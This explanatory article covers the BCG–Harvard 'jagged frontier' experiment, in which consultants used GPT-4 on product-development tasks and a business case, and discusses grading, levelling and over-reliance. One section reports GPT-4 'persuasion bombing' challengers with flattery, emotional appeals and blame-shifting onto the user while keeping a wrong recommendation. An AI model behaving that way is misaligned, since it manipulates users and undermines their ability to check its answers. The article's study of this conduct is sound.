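# The BCG Henderson Institute and the "Jagged Frontier" Experiment with GPT-4

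## The institute, its academic partners and the design of the experiment

The BCG Henderson Institute is the think tank of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy. In 2023 it ran an experiment with scholars from Harvard, Wharton, MIT and Warwick on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. 758 BCG consultants did tasks modelled on their daily work, some with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and some without. GPT-4 improved their work on a set of product-development tasks but made wrong answers more common on a business case. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged frontier".

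The study exists in two versions. The working paper came out on 18 September 2023, when, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work. The peer-reviewed version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), appeared online in *Organization Science* on 11 March 2026. Some numbers differ between the two versions, and for those the journal article is the better guide. BCG published its own account for managers, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, on 21 September 2023. It gives details of the procedure that the journal article leaves out, and the two disagree in a few places.

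### From corporate strategy to AI

BCG's founder, Bruce Henderson, developed concepts that business schools still teach, among them the growth-share matrix, a chart for deciding which of a company's businesses deserve investment. According to its own history, the BCG Henderson Institute grew out of the Strategy Institute, which Bolko von Oetinger, a senior partner, founded inside the firm in 1998. The present think tank opened on 30 April 2015, which would have been Henderson's hundredth birthday, and BCG (2015) at first called it the Bruce Henderson Institute. It combined the Strategy Institute with a fellowship programme for the firm's most accomplished thinkers and a new centre for macroeconomics. Martin Reeves, who had led the Strategy Institute since 2008, became the new institute's first global leader.

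François Candelon succeeded Reeves in 2019. The institute's history describes him as a "tech and AI expert", and its research moved toward those subjects. By 2021, according to an institute alumni list, consultants on rotation from BCG's offices were working in a "Tech & Biz Lab". A study of how companies retrain employees in an era of automation and AI won the Harvard Business Review's 2023 prize. The GPT-4 experiment dates from the same period. When BCG appointed Nikolaus Lang as the institute's global leader in June 2024, its announcement singled out Candelon's research on generative AI with Harvard Business School and other universities. Lang's background is in mobility, trade and geopolitics.

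The institute has since been renamed the BCG Institute. BCG's newsroom credited an analysis of AI infrastructure spending to the "BCG Institute" in October 2026, and Estrada (2026) used the same name in the Fortune article *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?*. It is the same think tank. The Henderson Institute's old web address now leads to a BCG Institute page headed *Our Latest Insights*, and the people who run the strategy, climate, macroeconomics and future-of-work teams held the same posts under the old name. A BCG press release of 20 April 2026 still used the name BCG Henderson Institute, so the name changed between then and October.

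### Who did what

Six of the study's nine authors are academics: Fabrizio Dell’Acqua, Edward McFowland III and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School and Katherine Kellogg of MIT's Sloan School of Management. The other three, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and Candelon, worked at the Henderson Institute.

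Who did what matters because BCG advises companies on adopting AI and so had a commercial stake in the outcome. Senior BCG professionals helped design the tasks. The company collected the data and gave them to the author team for analysis, which Dell'Acqua and Lakhani led. The financial support acknowledged in the published article came from Harvard Business School, through its Digital Data Design Institute and its research division.

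BCG's account and the published article differ on who designed the experiment. BCG wrote in 2023 that "we designed the study with input from" the professors. According to the article's statement of contributions, Dell’Acqua and Lakhani designed the experiment and oversaw it, and the BCG authors supported some of the analyses. The firm was therefore not entirely separate from the analysis, although in both accounts the academics led it. It also counts in the study's favour that BCG published a result in which its own consultants did worse with the new tool, but a firm that sells guidance on AI has little reason to hide evidence that AI is both powerful and risky.

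### The idea of a jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain their central term, the "jagged frontier", with a drawing. A dashed line stands for tasks that look about equally hard to human professionals. The frontier of AI ability does not follow that line, so two tasks on it can end up on opposite sides of the frontier, with AI assistance improving people's work on one and making it worse on the other. The drawing, which ChatGPT produced from the researchers' prompts, plots no data.

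In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post on the newsletter One Useful Thing that accompanied the working paper, Mollick made the idea more concrete by comparing the frontier to a fortress wall. Some towers jut far into the countryside, while other stretches fold back toward the castle. AI can do everything inside the wall, but nobody can see where the wall runs. Mollick's example is writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words, which a person might expect to be about equally difficult. GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count, because a language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which do not line up with words.

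These two pictures differ slightly. Mollick's wall marks the limit of what an AI system can do by itself, while the published article is about how using the system affects people's work. An AI's failure at a task doesn't harm the user if the output is obvious nonsense, because the user throws it away and loses only a few minutes. The harm comes from errors that look right. The published article gives this as one reason the frontier is hard to locate, since language models produce wrong answers that users find plausible. The experiment's business case tested this situation with a question that people could solve unaided but that the AI answered wrongly and convincingly.

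### How the experiment ran

The participants were volunteers and made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants, who do client work without managing others. BCG's write-up describes them as junior employees, all university graduates, who had worked for no more than four years on average; roughly half had been at the firm for a year or less. They were also highly selected, since BCG accepts only around 1% of applicants.

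After an initial survey, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two arms. In the first, 385 people did the inside-the-frontier tasks, which involved developing a product for a fictional footwear company. They answered up to 18 questions, ranging from brainstorming ideas for a shoe to segmenting the market and drafting a press release. In the second, 373 people did the outside-the-frontier task, a business case about a fictional clothing company with three brands. They used a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise the chief executive on which brand to invest in for growth.

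Everyone first completed a baseline task without AI that was similar to the main one. Participants in the product arm invented a new drink and planned its launch, while those in the business-case arm worked out which of the company's sales channels had the most potential. The researchers used the scores to measure each person's starting skill and later to see whether GPT-4 helped weaker or stronger performers more.

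Chance also determined who got to use GPT-4. Each arm had the same three groups:

| Group | Help with the main task | Product development | Business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No AI | 130 | 129 |
| GPT-only group | GPT-4 | 129 | 119 |
| GPT-plus-overview group | GPT-4 and a short training | 126 | 125 |

The groups were very similar in gender, native language, time at the firm, office location and openness to technology. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that participants were assigned to groups after the baseline task, but in BCG's write-up the assignment came first. The order hardly matters for the comparison between groups, because the assignment was random either way. It could have slightly affected the baseline scores if some consultants already knew they would get no AI and put in less effort.

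The training for the GPT-plus-overview group lasted about 30 minutes. Trainers taught participants good practice in writing prompts (the instructions a user types into the system), showed them an example, and then had them try GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished. In the business-case arm, trainers also showed how GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and cautioned against relying on it heavily for such problems. Because the training combined instruction with practice on a closely related task, the experiment cannot show which of the two caused any difference in behavior between this group and the GPT-only group.

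Participants with access to GPT-4 used it through a platform built for the company. It worked much like ChatGPT but logged every prompt and response, so the researchers could later see how people had used the tool as well as what they handed in. Everyone with access had the same model, GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with default settings. According to the published article, 97.6% of them used it at least once during the main task (BCG's write-up gives 99%).

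Graders then scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. For product development, the researchers hired ten MBA students, and three people independently rated each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. The business case had a correct answer, so BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. GPT-4 also graded the answers as a check on the human graders, and it agreed with them on the business case more than 97% of the time.

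Participants in laboratory experiments often have little reason to try, but BCG tied this one to pay and promotion. Consultants who made an honest effort received credit for an "office contribution", which counts toward the annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost that credit, and BCG named the top 20% to their supervisors. Consultants earned nothing extra for speed, and a senior BCG manager confirmed to the researchers that the firm's appraisals ignore the time a consultant spends, provided the work arrives by the deadline. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore expect their results to apply best to workplaces that value quality within a fixed period, and less well to a call centre or a factory that pays by the piece.

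### How the researchers placed the tasks

The researchers labelled tasks "inside" or "outside" the frontier based on pretests, which they repeated several times for both sets of tasks. A task counted as inside if GPT-4 could produce useful, high-quality work of the kind BCG delivers to clients from straightforward prompts. An executive at a large footwear company checked the 18 questions and found that they almost exactly matched the company's process for developing a shoe.

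The business case took more work to design. The researchers wanted a problem that consultants would do well on unaided but that participants could not solve by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. They adapted the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete by itself, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when the researchers gave it the instructions, the data and the interviews together. Participants could still get to the right brand by reading the interviews carefully or, as BCG's write-up points out, by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through more thoroughly. Being "outside the frontier" therefore meant that GPT-4 failed on a first, simple attempt, not that it could not do the task at all.

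This procedure settled part of the result in advance. The researchers picked one set of tasks because GPT-4 did them well and built another because it did them badly, so they had good reason to expect it to help on the first and cause trouble on the second. They could not learn from the pretests how people would respond. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, they had the interview notes in front of them, and a mistake could cost them money. The business-case arm is informative mainly because it shows whether they would catch a persuasive error under those conditions.

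The definition of the jagged frontier also requires that the tasks look equally hard to people, and the evidence for this is weaker. Dell’Acqua and colleagues report that they designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex. They also surveyed 11 managing directors and partners at BCG, who confirmed that the tasks called on skills that matter for hiring, performance and promotion, but this establishes the tasks' relevance to the job rather than their difficulty. The two arms also differ in form. One consists of many short open-ended questions that graders rate on a scale, and the other is a single problem with a right answer. Any difference between their results therefore reflects the kind of work as well as its position relative to the frontier.

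Before the experiment, the researchers filed a preregistration with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. It committed them to their design, outcome measures and main analyses, which guards the comparisons between people with and without GPT-4 against being picked afterwards because they came out well. An endnote to the published article acknowledges that the preregistration contained neither the concept of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. The frontier is the researchers' interpretation of those comparisons, and it rests on a choice of tasks to which they had not publicly committed.

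One realistic task on which capable people do worse with AI, alongside others on which they do better, is enough to show that such a boundary exists. The ratio of 18 tasks to one does not indicate how much of a consultant's work lies on each side, since the researchers chose both numbers. Estimating that would require a representative sample of consulting work, selected without regard to how GPT-4 performs. The nearest thing to a hint is a remark in the working paper, which Mollick quotes in the One Useful Thing post, that GPT-4 "proved surprisingly capable" and that the team struggled to find a task on which skilled people would consistently beat it. This might mean such tasks were already rare in 2023, but the search left out everything that consultants themselves often get wrong, where an AI system's mistakes might be just as frequent and even harder to notice.

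## Product development: faster work, higher ratings and more similar ideas

The consultants in the product-development arm had 90 minutes to take a shoe from first idea to launch. They first had to propose at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at an underserved market or sport. Later, they had to write a marketing slogan for each group of customers, choose people for a focus group and write an inspirational memo telling employees why the product would beat its competitors. The last task, which was deliberately long, was to outline a magazine article of about 2,500 words on how they had developed the shoe.

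Most of the questions build on earlier answers, as they would in a real project. Someone who picked a promising shoe at the start could benefit from that choice right through to the press release, so the 18 results are not independent tests of GPT-4.

### Quality, completion and speed

The published results for the three groups are as follows.

| | Control group | GPT-only group | GPT-plus-overview group |
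|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.37 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes taken to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |

GPT-4 raised quality by 1.31 points in the GPT-only group and 1.48 points in the GPT-plus-overview group, an average increase of about 32%. This is a large effect for people who otherwise performed much alike. The rank statistics that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen member of the GPT-only group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 93% of the time, compared with 98% for the GPT-plus-overview group. The short training overview added 0.17 points, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance.

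The study's abstract summarizes the other two rows as "12.2% more tasks" and "25.1% more quickly". Both figures compare the average of the two GPT-4 groups with the control group. The completion rate was 9.0 percentage points higher than the control group's in one GPT-4 group and 11.1 points higher in the other. The average difference, about 10 points, is 12.2% of the control group's 82.4%. On average, people with GPT-4 completed slightly under two more tasks out of 18.

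The speed figure of 25.1% is also an average of the two GPT groups. The GPT-only group reached the last task 27.6% sooner than the control group, and the GPT-plus-overview group reached it 22.5% sooner. The researchers timed only the first 17 tasks because nobody could leave early. Anyone who finished those in an hour had to spend the remaining half hour on the last task, an article outline. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would have finished the whole assignment sooner with GPT-4. The 90-minute limit may also have hidden part of the difference, because it capped the times of the slowest people.

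### Why the quality gain fell from 40% to 32%

Many accounts of the experiment give a larger quality gain of more than 40%. That number comes from the working paper, where Dell’Acqua and colleagues reported gains of 38% and 42.5% over a control average of 4.1. BCG's write-up gave 40%. Neither the working paper nor the main text of the published article explains the change, and the article does not mention the earlier figure.

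The likely cause is a new set of grades. Two people, either BCG staff or MBA students, graded each answer in the working paper, while three MBA students did so in the published article. Completion, timing and the gains in points when GPT-4 did the grading are identical in the two versions, so the consultants' answers evidently stayed the same while the human grades changed. The new graders gave the control group slightly higher grades and saw a smaller gap between it and the other groups.

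The 32% figure is the better one to use because it is based on more grades per answer and was peer reviewed. But the older figure is still in use. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, cite the *Organization Science* article for quality gains "exceeding 40%". The size of the drop when the graders changed shows how much the result depends on who marks the answers.

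### Whether the graders rewarded polish

GPT-4 writes fluent, well-organised prose, and graders may have mistaken that for better thinking. There is no correct answer to "invent a shoe", so nobody could check the marks against the facts. Dell’Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that subjective grades may be biased and call this a key limitation. They tried several other ways of grading:

| Graders | What they judged | Control average | Gain, GPT-only | Gain, GPT-plus-overview |
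|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students (main result) | All 18 tasks | 4.37 | 1.31 (30%) | 1.48 (34%) |
| GPT-4 | All 18 tasks | 7.10 | 1.22 (17%) | 1.35 (19%) |
| Shoe-design experts | All 18 tasks | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
| Shoe-design experts | Creativity of single ideas from the first task | 4.04 | 0.47 (12%) | 0.57 (14%) |

The percentage gains in GPT-4's grading look low mainly because it gave the control group such high marks. In points, the gain was almost the same as in the MBA students' grading. GPT-4's grades are a weak check on bias, though, because a model may well favor its own style when grading text that it largely wrote.

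The design experts' grades are more useful. These graders were students of product or industrial design with experience in footwear, so "expert" may overstate their expertise, but they knew more about shoes than MBA students do. When they graded all 18 tasks, they found larger gains than the original graders had. Accounting for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed the results.

The last row reports a test that removed most of the presentation. Experts saw one shoe idea at a time, in random order, and were told to judge creativity and ignore grammar and spelling. GPT-4's advantage shrank to well under half its original size but did not disappear, so the ideas themselves seem to have been somewhat better. Much of the overall gain must come from elsewhere, such as the explanations, plans and memos built around the idea. Some of that gain is real quality, because a consultant's job includes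 writing clear memos. However, the checks cannot rule out that all the human graders shared a taste for confident, tidy text. In the business case, graders rated GPT-4 users' arguments as more coherent even when the recommendation was wrong.

A later study, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), separated ideas from their presentation more directly. It compared product ideas from GPT-4 and from people by potential customers' stated willingness to buy. GPT-4's ideas did better on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Having an AI model rewrite the human ideas in its own style made no meaningful difference to whether customers wanted the product, so better pitching did not explain the advantage in that setting. This makes it less likely that the consultants' gains came only from better presentation. However, the later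 study tested GPT-4's own ideas rather than professionals working with it, and Mollick is an author of both studies.

### Weaker and stronger consultants

The study's best-known secondary finding is that GPT-4 helped weaker consultants most. The researchers split the consultants who had GPT-4 into two halves by their score on the baseline task, in which they had invented a drink without AI. BCG reported that the lower half improved by 43% and the upper half by 17%. The published article reports the same pattern but gives no percentages in its text. The Digital Data Design Institute's summary of the article puts the gains at 31% and 11%, and again nobody explains the revision.

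These percentages compare each half with its own earlier score, not with the control group, so they are affected by regression to the mean. Test scores depend on both skill and luck. People picked for a low first score include some who were just unlucky, so as a group they tend to score higher next time whatever happens, while people picked for a high first score tend to score lower.

A made-up example shows how this can look like levelling. Two equally good consultants both deserve a 5, but on the baseline task one has a bad half hour and gets a 4 while the other gets a 6. With GPT-4, both then get a 6. The first appears to have improved by 50% and the second not at all, although the tool helped them equally.

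The reported comparison does not account for regression to the mean. The researchers could have split the control group in the same way and subtracted the amount its lower half caught up without AI. They had the data, but neither the working paper nor the main text of the published article shows such a split. Baseline scores were also a poor guide to later ones. Someone who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task. This could mean that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between consultants, or that baseline scores depended heavily on luck, in which case regression to the mean would be strong. The benefit to stronger consultants is easier to believe, because regression to the mean would have pulled their scores down.

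The published scores varied more among people who used GPT-4 than in the control group, although BCG wrote that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the variation in people's performance. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.45 in the control group, 0.61 in the GPT-only group and 0.52 in the GPT-plus-overview group. BCG seems to have compared the baseline task with the main one, using GPT-4's grades. A baseline score averages five answers and a main score up to 18, so chance affects main scores less and they would vary less even without AI.

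Weaker consultants may well have gained more, but the experiment does not show how much more, and the 43% and 17% figures should not be quoted as the effect of GPT-4.

### How the result compares with other experiments

Levelling is more credible because other early experiments, several of them summarised by Cruces and colleagues, also found it. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of 444 college-educated professionals doing writing tasks. Those given ChatGPT finished faster and the quality of their work rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, with larger gains for those who were initially weaker. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with gains of 30% to 34% for novices or less skilled agents and little change for the most experienced.

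Otis and colleagues found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya. Access to an AI business assistant helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly, with no significant effect on average revenues and profits.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made learning materials in a university course, suggests that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. The support agents had an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues, and the BCG consultants had tasks that GPT-4 was known to do well. The Kenyan entrepreneurs got open-ended advice and had to decide which of it to follow, which takes business sense. This explanation came after the results, so those results don't test it. The outcomes also differ, since a grader can score a memo within weeks, while a shop's profits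 depend on many things no adviser controls.

In a newer experiment, Cruces and colleagues avoided the regression problem by grouping people by education instead of by a first score, which luck can raise or lower. Between September and November 2025, they gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a workplace problem to solve, some with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and some without. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and 0.834 in the more educated group, which cut the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its size without AI.

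Afterwards everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. The people who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, but a gap of 0.200 between the education groups reappeared among them. AI had narrowed the gap in what people could produce with its help much more than in what they could do alone. This is good evidence that AI can narrow gaps between education groups in a broad population on a suitable task, but it provides little evidence about differences among highly selected consultants.

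### Leaving GPT-4's drafts alone

BCG concluded from the product-development tasks that "human efforts to enhance GPT-4 outputs decrease quality". It reported that participants fell by about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% that their submission departed from GPT-4's draft. BCG advised companies to treat AI output on such tasks as a plausible final draft, check it against their own standards and otherwise leave it largely unchanged.

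In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how far consultants' answers departed from GPT-4's. For each answer, they found the most similar response that GPT-4 had given the participant. They counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divided by the length of the longer text. They then subtracted the result from 1 to get a score they called "retainment", which runs from 0 for an answer with nothing in common to 1 for an exact copy. The most common average was about 0.87, which a person could reach by changing a few words. Most consultants came close to copying and pasting, and those who had received the training copied more.

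The link between copying and quality is only a correlation, because the consultants chose how much to edit. Those who prompted GPT-4 well may have got good drafts that needed few changes, while those with poor drafts had more to repair. Heavy editing would then be associated with low marks without causing them. The measure also misses answers that combine several GPT-4 responses, so a consultant who merged the best parts of three drafts would look like someone who had ignored the tool. The working paper is therefore more cautious than BCG's write-up, and the researchers note in it that they could not tell careless copying from skilful prompting. To find out whether editing does harm, they would have had to randomly assign who could edit.

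There are two further reasons to doubt this finding. The effect looks much smaller in points than in ranks. In the working paper, a complete rewrite and an exact copy differ by about 1.2 points out of 10, so 10% more editing is associated with a loss of only 0.12 points. GPT-4 also seems to have done the scoring, because the fitted line gives a score of about 7.55 even to an answer that kept none of GPT-4's text, whereas human graders gave GPT-4 users less than 6 on average. If so, the finding is that GPT-4 gave higher scores to answers that stayed closer to its own text, which would be unsurprising even if the editing had improved the answers.

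### More similar ideas

Individual consultants with GPT-4 submitted better lists of shoe ideas, but the lists were more alike. BCG put the loss of diversity at 41% compared with the control group. This loss is the other finding that appears in BCG's write-up but not in the main text of the published article.

To measure variety, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran each idea from the first task through Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. This program turns a text into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning, so two ideas can count as similar even if they share no words. To compare two ideas, they multiplied the lists number by number and added up the results, which gives a higher total the closer the ideas are in meaning. They compared each participant's ideas with those of everyone else in the same group and averaged the totals, so a high average means low variety.

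The working paper shows a clear difference between the groups but does not contain the 41% figure, and BCG does not explain how it turned similarity scores into a percentage, so the figure should not be read as 41% fewer distinct ideas. The evidence that ideas were more similar with GPT-4 is stronger. The researchers also put the question to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions with no human involved, and those answers were the most alike. The answers of consultants using GPT-4 were less alike than ChatGPT's own but more alike than those of people working without it. This is what one would expect if everybody was using the same model to answer the same question.

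Similarity between ideas doesn't hurt a manager who needs one decent product plan, but it can greatly hurt a company that collects hundreds of ideas in order to develop the best one, because near-duplicates add little to the search. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cautioned that they had measured whole lists, and that the best ideas on those lists might not have converged in the same way.

Later research supports the basic finding. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which evaluators judged individual stories more creative when writers had AI-generated ideas, but different writers' stories were more alike. Terwiesch and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's product ideas were better on average than people's but less varied. They also reanalysed data from three other studies of AI and creativity and found that AI-generated ideas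 were less diverse in all three, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

How much variety is lost depends on the model and how people use it. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased variety, as did giving the model randomly chosen personas or design constraints. Having people identify unmet needs and AI propose solutions worked particularly well. Generating more ideas, which costs almost nothing with AI, also helped. As the researchers increased the number from 100 to 1,000, the range of AI ideas came close to that of people's, although AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored.

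## The business case: more wrong answers, and how consultants relied on GPT-4

In the business case, consultants advised Harold Van Muylders, the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company called Kleding. He could invest in only one of its three brands, Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids, and wanted the one that would do most for revenue growth. The consultants had to choose a brand, justify the choice with data or quotations from the interviews, and suggest how to improve the brand. The answer depended on details in the interview notes. According to the Digital Data Design Institute, GPT-4 handled the surface figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

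The published results for the three groups are as follows.

| | Control group | GPT-only group | GPT-plus-overview group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### One result, three figures

Of the 244 people who had GPT-4, 159 (65.2%) picked the right brand, compared with 84.5% of the control group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report this gap as a fall of 19 percentage points, while BCG reported that people with GPT-4 did 23% worse. The exact gap is 19.3 percentage points, which is 23% of the control group's rate. The abstract of the published article describes AI users as "19% less likely" to answer correctly, which should read 19 percentage points. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% in the control group to 34.8% with GPT-4.

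Even so, nearly two-thirds of the people with GPT-4 got the case right, although the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Many of them presumably rejected that answer or used further prompts to get a different one. BCG's statement that even participants who had received a warning "did not challenge its output" is too strong, since 60% of that group chose the right brand.

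### Why the training did not help

Despite the trainers' warning about this kind of problem, the GPT-plus-overview group did 10.6 percentage points worse than the people who had GPT-4 and no training. This gap is significant only at the 10% level. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 8% to 10% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of more than 20 points to, at most, a small benefit.

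BCG suggested that the training had made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. It may instead have taught them to give the tool more of the work. Trained users finished nearly five minutes sooner than untrained ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and in the product-development arm they copied more of GPT-4's text. The results fit either explanation. The training was mostly about writing good prompts, with the warning as one part of it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a course devoted to checking AI output.

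### Better arguments for the wrong brand

Two sets of graders, BCG consultants and business school students, also scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. They did not know which brand was correct. GPT-4 raised these scores by 18% in the GPT-only group and 25% in the GPT-plus-overview group.

Among people who chose the wrong brand, the control group averaged 5.3 out of 10. Those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after adjustment for their backgrounds and baseline scores. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 would therefore score around 7, while the control group's right ones averaged just under 6. The comparison is rough because only 20 people in the control group got the case wrong. But these numbers suggest that a manager who judges memos by how well they are argued would often prefer a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without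 it.

### Over-reliance

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output without checking it as much as the task requires. The control group showed that consultants could solve the case, and those given GPT-4 did not have to use its output. In informal conversations with BCG, many said they had found its reasoning very convincing. BCG points out that GPT-4 wrote this reasoning after its recommendation, as a justification for an answer it had already given.

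BCG reported a 17% fall in performance even among the consultants who had done best on the baseline task, so skill gave only limited protection. The shorter working times are also consistent with over-reliance, but they don't prove it, because GPT-4 reduces the time spent typing as well as thinking.

Psychologists had studied similar behavior with other automated systems for decades under the name "automation bias". *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, offers a mathematical explanation. A recruiter uses a signal from an AI system to work out the probability that a candidate is good. The recruiter can then go with the likelier verdict or spend an amount of effort, C, to find out for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1, and effort is measured in the same units, checking is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. With C at 0.2, a recruiter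 who is 90% sure gains only 0.1 on average by checking, and so does not check.

A more accurate AI leaves the recruiter nearly sure about more candidates, so the recruiter leaves more of them unchecked. No errors get through if the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everybody, or if it is perfect, because there are none to catch. Errors get through only when the AI's accuracy is between these extremes, so improving a mediocre system can make the joint decisions worse. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which isn't so for real recruiters, but Dell'Acqua expects the same tension to remain without that assumption.

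To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applicants for a software job purely on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They judged four applications without AI and eight with AI and feedback on their choices, and the main results come from the remaining 32.

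Recruiters were more accurate on average with AI than without it, whatever the AI's quality. Those with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system and followed its advice more often. They were also slightly less accurate, but this difference was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the study, Collins (2024) used the paper's regression results to calculate plain accuracy rates of 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. Collins doubts that the difference between the two systems would survive a replication, because it only just reached significance on the confidence measure. The descriptions of the systems also differed in several words besides the accuracy figure, so nobody can tell which change recruiters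 reacted to. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick's 2024 book on working with AI, overstates the result in a passage Collins quotes, which says that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none.

The recruiter study is decent evidence that people pay less attention when their AI is more accurate, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result. The consultants were also in a harder position, because each recruiter knew how often the system erred (15% or 25% of cases), while the consultants had only a general warning about GPT-4 or no warning at all.

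### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

Asking an AI to check its own answer does not help much. Randazzo and colleagues examined this problem in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), using the logs from the business case. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, published by MIT Sloan, Walsh describes what happened when 72 consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestions or pointed out problems with them.

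GPT-4's replies followed a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and other support for it. When the consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the questioning continued, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. Some replies shifted the blame to the user. In one, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had not provided any financial data.

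Accounts of the study differ on the number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a Harvard Business Review article, reports 244 consultants, everyone who had GPT-4 for the business case. The 72 are probably the ones who tried to check its answers. Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts. That would be about 60 for each of the 72, or two a minute for half an hour, so the total more likely covers all 244.

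The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote, but it is harder to establish how far its rhetoric changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group whose AI answered challenges in a neutral tone. The pattern could also arise in a system that wasn't built to persuade. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which already contained a wrong recommendation and the reasons for it by the time consultants challenged GPT-4. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, makes the related objection that a model told to validate its answer will defend it, because it imitates how people respond to the same request.

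The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and companies to run separate AI systems that criticise the first system's output.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The 2023 working paper had already described two ways in which consultants combined their own work with GPT-4's. "Centaurs", named after the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth, divided the work, keeping some parts for themselves and giving others to the AI. "Cyborgs" interleaved their work with the AI's throughout. The published article leaves this analysis to a separate paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), in which Randazzo and colleagues added a third pattern. They studied the logs of the same 244 people and interviewed participants afterwards. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, gives the shares and the effects on skill:

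| Pattern | Share of consultants | How they used GPT-4 | Reported effect on skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Back-and-forth at every stage | Learned to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Specific questions within a process they controlled | Deepened their business knowledge |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed over nearly the whole task | No gain of either kind |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts and submitted GPT-4's output.

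Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. But participants chose how to work, so the differences may reflect the people rather than their methods. A consultant who already suspected that the interviews mattered had good reason to keep control of the analysis, and would probably have done well with any method. Four of the researchers, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), write in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that participants were not given different instructions about how to work with AI. But 125 of the 244 had taken the short training in prompting, which could well have influenced how they worked.

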